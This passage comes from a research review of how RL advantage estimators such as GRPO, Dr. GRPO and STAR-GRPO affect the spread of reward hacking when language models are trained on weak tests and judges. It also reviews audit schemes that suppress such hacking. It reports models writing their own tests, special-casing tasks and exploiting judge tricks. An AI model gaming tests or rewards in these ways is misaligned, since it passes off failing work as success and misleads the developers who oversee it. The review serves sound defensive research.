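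In the runs with the original tests, programs that passed those tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of accepted rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share also stayed flat in a small Llama model and fell slightly in a small DeepSeek model. Zhang trained both models again for 800 steps with three new seeds each and still saw no growth, but could easily have missed a moderate rise in the Llama runs. After 400 steps, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests did only 0.2 percentage points better on held-out tasks than those trained on the original tests.

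Zhang examined all 2,821 of these false passes from the Qwen runs and confirmed that about 48% were incorrect programs. Many of the others had failed the extra tests because of problems with the tests themselves.

In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted rollout, every accepted rollout was a false pass, so all of the positive advantage went to false passes. Even so, GRPO's extra weight on rare successes was evidently not enough to make these errors spread.

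Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, and on the task with the largest persistent source of errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. An off-by-one error in one task also gives the model little help with the next, whereas a self-written test function can work on every task. This difference in reusability would explain why the LeetCode trick spread and the MBPP errors did not, but nobody varied reusability alone.

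There are two reasons for caution about Zhang's result. The Qwen model gained only 2 to 3 points on held-out MBPP tasks, so there was little learning that could have amplified an exploit. The models also passed the original tests more often as training went on, so even where the share of passes that were false stayed flat, false passes became slightly more common.

### Evidence for each estimator

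Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used Dr. GRPO as a baseline in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used a large "gold" reward model to represent true quality and trained a smaller reward model on its preferences. They then trained language models against the smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

When Dr. GRPO trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to write summaries, the training reward kept rising while the gold reward peaked and then collapsed. The small reward model's accuracy on the new summaries fell towards 50%, or chance. On general instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate against human-written answers fell from 37.8% to 26.9%, averaged over three runs, but a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on summaries rose from 35.6% to 89.9%. Dropping the standard deviation therefore does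 not prevent reward hacking, but whether it helped is unknown because there was no matching GRPO baseline. A learned reward model's graded errors also differ from a single rare exploit.

Ono and colleagues then changed the advantages by giving less weight to responses whose advantage would switch sign after a small change to the reward model's final layer. In the Pythia summary runs, the final win rate was 60.0%, compared with 21.0% under Dr. GRPO. A rule for computing advantages can therefore change the outcome of training if it uses more than the rewards. This rule needs a reward model with a final layer to perturb, so it can't be used when the rewards come from a test suite.

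The runs with the clearest before-and-after evidence are:

| Estimator | Source and task | Start | End | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Li and colleagues: self-written tests on LeetCode | 24.2% of rollouts | 53.4% | 1 |
| GRPO | Lyu and colleagues: maths with a judge, two planted tricks | 1.4% to 2.6% of responses | Took off by step 60 in every run | 6 |
| GRPO | Zhang: Python with weak tests, Qwen model | 14.5% of accepted rollouts | 15.2% | 5 |
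| Dr. GRPO | Ono and colleagues: general instructions, 1.5B Qwen model | 37.8% win rate | 26.9% win rate | 3 |
| PPO | *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*: price wars in a simulated market | About 10%, by design | 56% and 58% | 2 |

In the Dr. GRPO runs by Egashira and colleagues, arithmetic collapsed when the verifier accepted the word "python". In the refusal experiment, reported hacking was higher under RLOO than under GRPO. None of the studies discussed here counted exploits of a flawed verifier on coding or maths tasks under RLOO, REINFORCE++ or PPO. Other researchers may have done so, but for now the predictions about these three estimators rest mostly on formulas.

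### Putting audits into the advantage

Audits can supply what the ordinary reward lacks. In the scheme Li and colleagues studied, a check that takes little compute scores every rollout, and a stronger check, such as the full test suite, examines some of the rollouts that passed. The developer must choose which passing rollouts to examine and what reward to give an exploit that the stronger check catches.

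Removing the reward may not be enough. Suppose the special-casing program is the only success in a group of eight on the delivery task. If an audit lowers its reward from 1 to 0, all eight rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. If the audit lowers it to −1, the exploit's advantage changes from +2.65 to −2.65, and the advantage of each failure changes from −0.38 to +0.38. The update then pushes the model away from the exploit as strongly as it would have pushed towards it.

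Li and colleagues used this mirrored penalty and audited the groups with the fewest passes first. A lone exploit in a group of eight rollouts has an advantage of +2.65, and one check catches it. If seven of the eight are exploits, each has an advantage of +0.38, so reversing the same total takes seven checks. GRPO's emphasis on lone successes helps rare exploits grow, but it also means that each check on them reverses more advantage.

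On LeetCode, the choice of what to audit made a large difference. The partial audits in this table examined about a third of the accepted rollouts:

| Rollouts audited | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploits in steps 31–40 (%) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4 | 1 |
| Random accepted rollouts | Mirrored penalty | 45.6 to 55.8 | 3 |
| Random groups | Mirrored penalty | 36.3 to 51.7 | 3 |
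| Groups with the fewest passes | Mirrored penalty | 0.0 to 0.2 | 3 |
| All accepted rollouts | Same as a failure | 1.4 to 21.1 | 3 |
| All accepted rollouts | Mirrored penalty | 0.0 | 3 |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many checks as auditing random groups, because there were fewer passes to audit as the exploit disappeared. Held-out accuracy was about the same. The result in the fifth row is surprising, since the model was then training on effectively correct rewards. It happened partly because some correct programs also defined their own tests, so rewarding them sustained that behavior.

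The same researchers ran some of the few comparisons of training with and without division by the standard deviation, although all of their runs used audits. The runs used Countdown-Code, where the model can cheat on a number puzzle by changing the target. One method audited each accepted rollout with 28% probability and increased the penalty for a caught exploit so that the average reward matched that of a full audit. With this method, the final exploit rate was 0.8% without dividing by the standard deviation and 19.1% when dividing by it, in one run each.

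GRPO's cap on advantages explains the difference, because it limits penalties as well as rewards. A caught exploit received a reward of −5.94, compared with 1.2 for a pass and 0.2 for an ordinary failure. In a group with four exploits and four failures, if the audit catches one exploit, that exploit gets an advantage of −2.42 under GRPO and the other three get +0.59 each. The total advantage on exploits, averaged over which ones the audit might catch, is close to zero. It is clearly negative without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

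When Li and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest passes instead, the exploit nearly disappeared, whether or not they divided by the standard deviation. Dropping the division also raised the share of correct rollouts late in training by 4 to 11 points across three pairs of runs, but made responses longer. These results support dropping the division when rewards contain large corrections, but they don't show that doing so would slow an exploit without audits.

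The researchers also added up the advantages on exploits at each run's starting checkpoint. The sign of the total correctly predicted whether training would suppress the exploit (negative) or the exploit would persist (positive) in 33 of 39 runs. The size of the total was less useful. In one pilot, training with an audit rule that made the total more negative ended with exploits in 47.8% of rollouts, compared with 31.3% under the simpler rule of auditing the groups with the fewest passes.

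All these runs began when about a quarter or more of the rollouts were exploits, and most lasted only 40 steps. The penalties also depend on the stronger check being reliable. If it has its own loophole, the penalties would push the model towards that loophole.

### Weighting rewards by reliability

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second score for every rollout instead of auditing a few. If the training score is much higher than the second score, the rollout gets a reliability weight below 1. The weight affects both the rollout's own advantage and the group statistics that determine the other rollouts' advantages.

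Both parts are necessary. Suppose a lone exploit in a group of eight has a reliability of 0.1. If a developer computes GRPO's advantages first and applies the weight afterwards, the exploit's advantage drops from +2.65 to +0.27, but the seven failures keep their −0.38. Lowering the probability of those failures still raises the exploit's probability. STAR-GRPO limits the exploit's advantage to +0.1 and each failure's to about −0.014.

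Tian and colleagues tested this on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One language model scored the answers against a rubric for the training reward, a second scored them without the rubric to provide the reliability weights, and a third judged the results independently. Compared with GRPO, STAR-GRPO raised the independent score from 0.271 to 0.317. It also reduced, from 24.6% to 22.0%, the share of rubric points that the training judge awarded but the independent judge did not. The training score was slightly lower, at 0.549 instead of 0.564. The effect is useful but much smaller than that of the best LeetCode audits.

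In another experiment, the exploit relied on a mismatch between how the language model and the reward model encode text. GRPO's training reward rose from −1.9 to 9.6 as its responses grew to the maximum length. STAR-GRPO avoided this, and its reward for correctly encoded text rose from 3.1 to 4.9. But STAR-GRPO also trained on that corrected reward, so we can't credit the improvement to its reliability weights. The average weight never fell below 0.98, which suggests that the weights had little effect.

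Reliability weights can shrink an exploit's advantage to zero but, unlike a mirrored penalty, do not make it negative. In one LeetCode run, auditing eight of the lowest-pass groups at each step and treating caught exploits as ordinary failures left the exploit rate at 46.4%. In another run, with the mirrored penalty, the rate fell to 0.04%. This suggests that weakening the reward for some exploits may not be enough when others go undetected. STAR-GRPO scores every rollout twice, so it should miss fewer exploits, but it can't detect one that raises both scores equally.

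### What a delay is worth

A slower estimator helps if the run ends before the exploit takes off. The main runs of Lyu and colleagues lasted 300 steps, and by their timing formula, the least exposed trick that took off in those runs should have done so around step 144. If Dr. GRPO slowed it by the factor of 2.3 calculated above, it would take off around step 330, after the run ended. The most exposed trick in the two-trick runs would be delayed only from about step 59 to about step 136.

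But if honest learning slows by the same factor, 300 slow steps leave the model roughly where 130 fast steps would have. The developer could get the same result in less than half the computing time by stopping the faster run at step 130. A delay is better than early stopping only if honest learning slows less than the exploit does.

In the summary experiment by Ono and colleagues, the gold model's score under Dr. GRPO peaked when the trained model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 100. The training reward was still rising at that point, so the decline appeared only in the gold model's score. A slower decline would give a developer more time to notice it and stop training, but only if the developer measured quality with something other than the training reward.

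A delay also gives limited warning, because most of the added time passes before a check of 200 outputs is likely to find the exploit. In the growth-time calculation, an exploit that grows from 0.1% to 50% of outputs spends about nine-tenths of that time below 1%. A check of 200 outputs has an 18% chance of including the exploit when its rate is 0.1%, and an 87% chance when its rate is 1%. Checking more outputs would help find exploits earlier under any estimator.

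Some delays are short. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first trick to take off in each of two runs, another took off only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In one of the LeetCode runs, Li and colleagues audited a tenth of the accepted rollouts and used a much heavier penalty. The exploit rate fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, rose to 10.2% by steps 36 to 40, and reached 44.9% within the first ten steps of a continuation. A developer who had evaluated the run at step 20 would have thought the exploit was gone. A slower estimator could also make a short pilot run look safe.

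The LeetCode experiments also give the best evidence that extra time can be valuable. Auditing up to one-fifth of the accepted rollouts, chosen from the groups with the fewest passes, reduced the exploit rate to 0.12% and 0.27% in two runs that started from step 80 of unaudited training. In the pilot that started from step 120, auditing up to the same share left the exploit rate at 31.3%.

Audits probably work better early because groups containing an exploit have more passes as the exploit spreads. In the LeetCode runs where a caught exploit only lost its reward, the share of exploits in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. An exploit in such a group has a small advantage, so catching it reverses less of the push towards the exploit. If a slower estimator kept the exploit rare for another 40 steps, a small audit budget might still be enough, but Li and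 colleagues did not test that combination.
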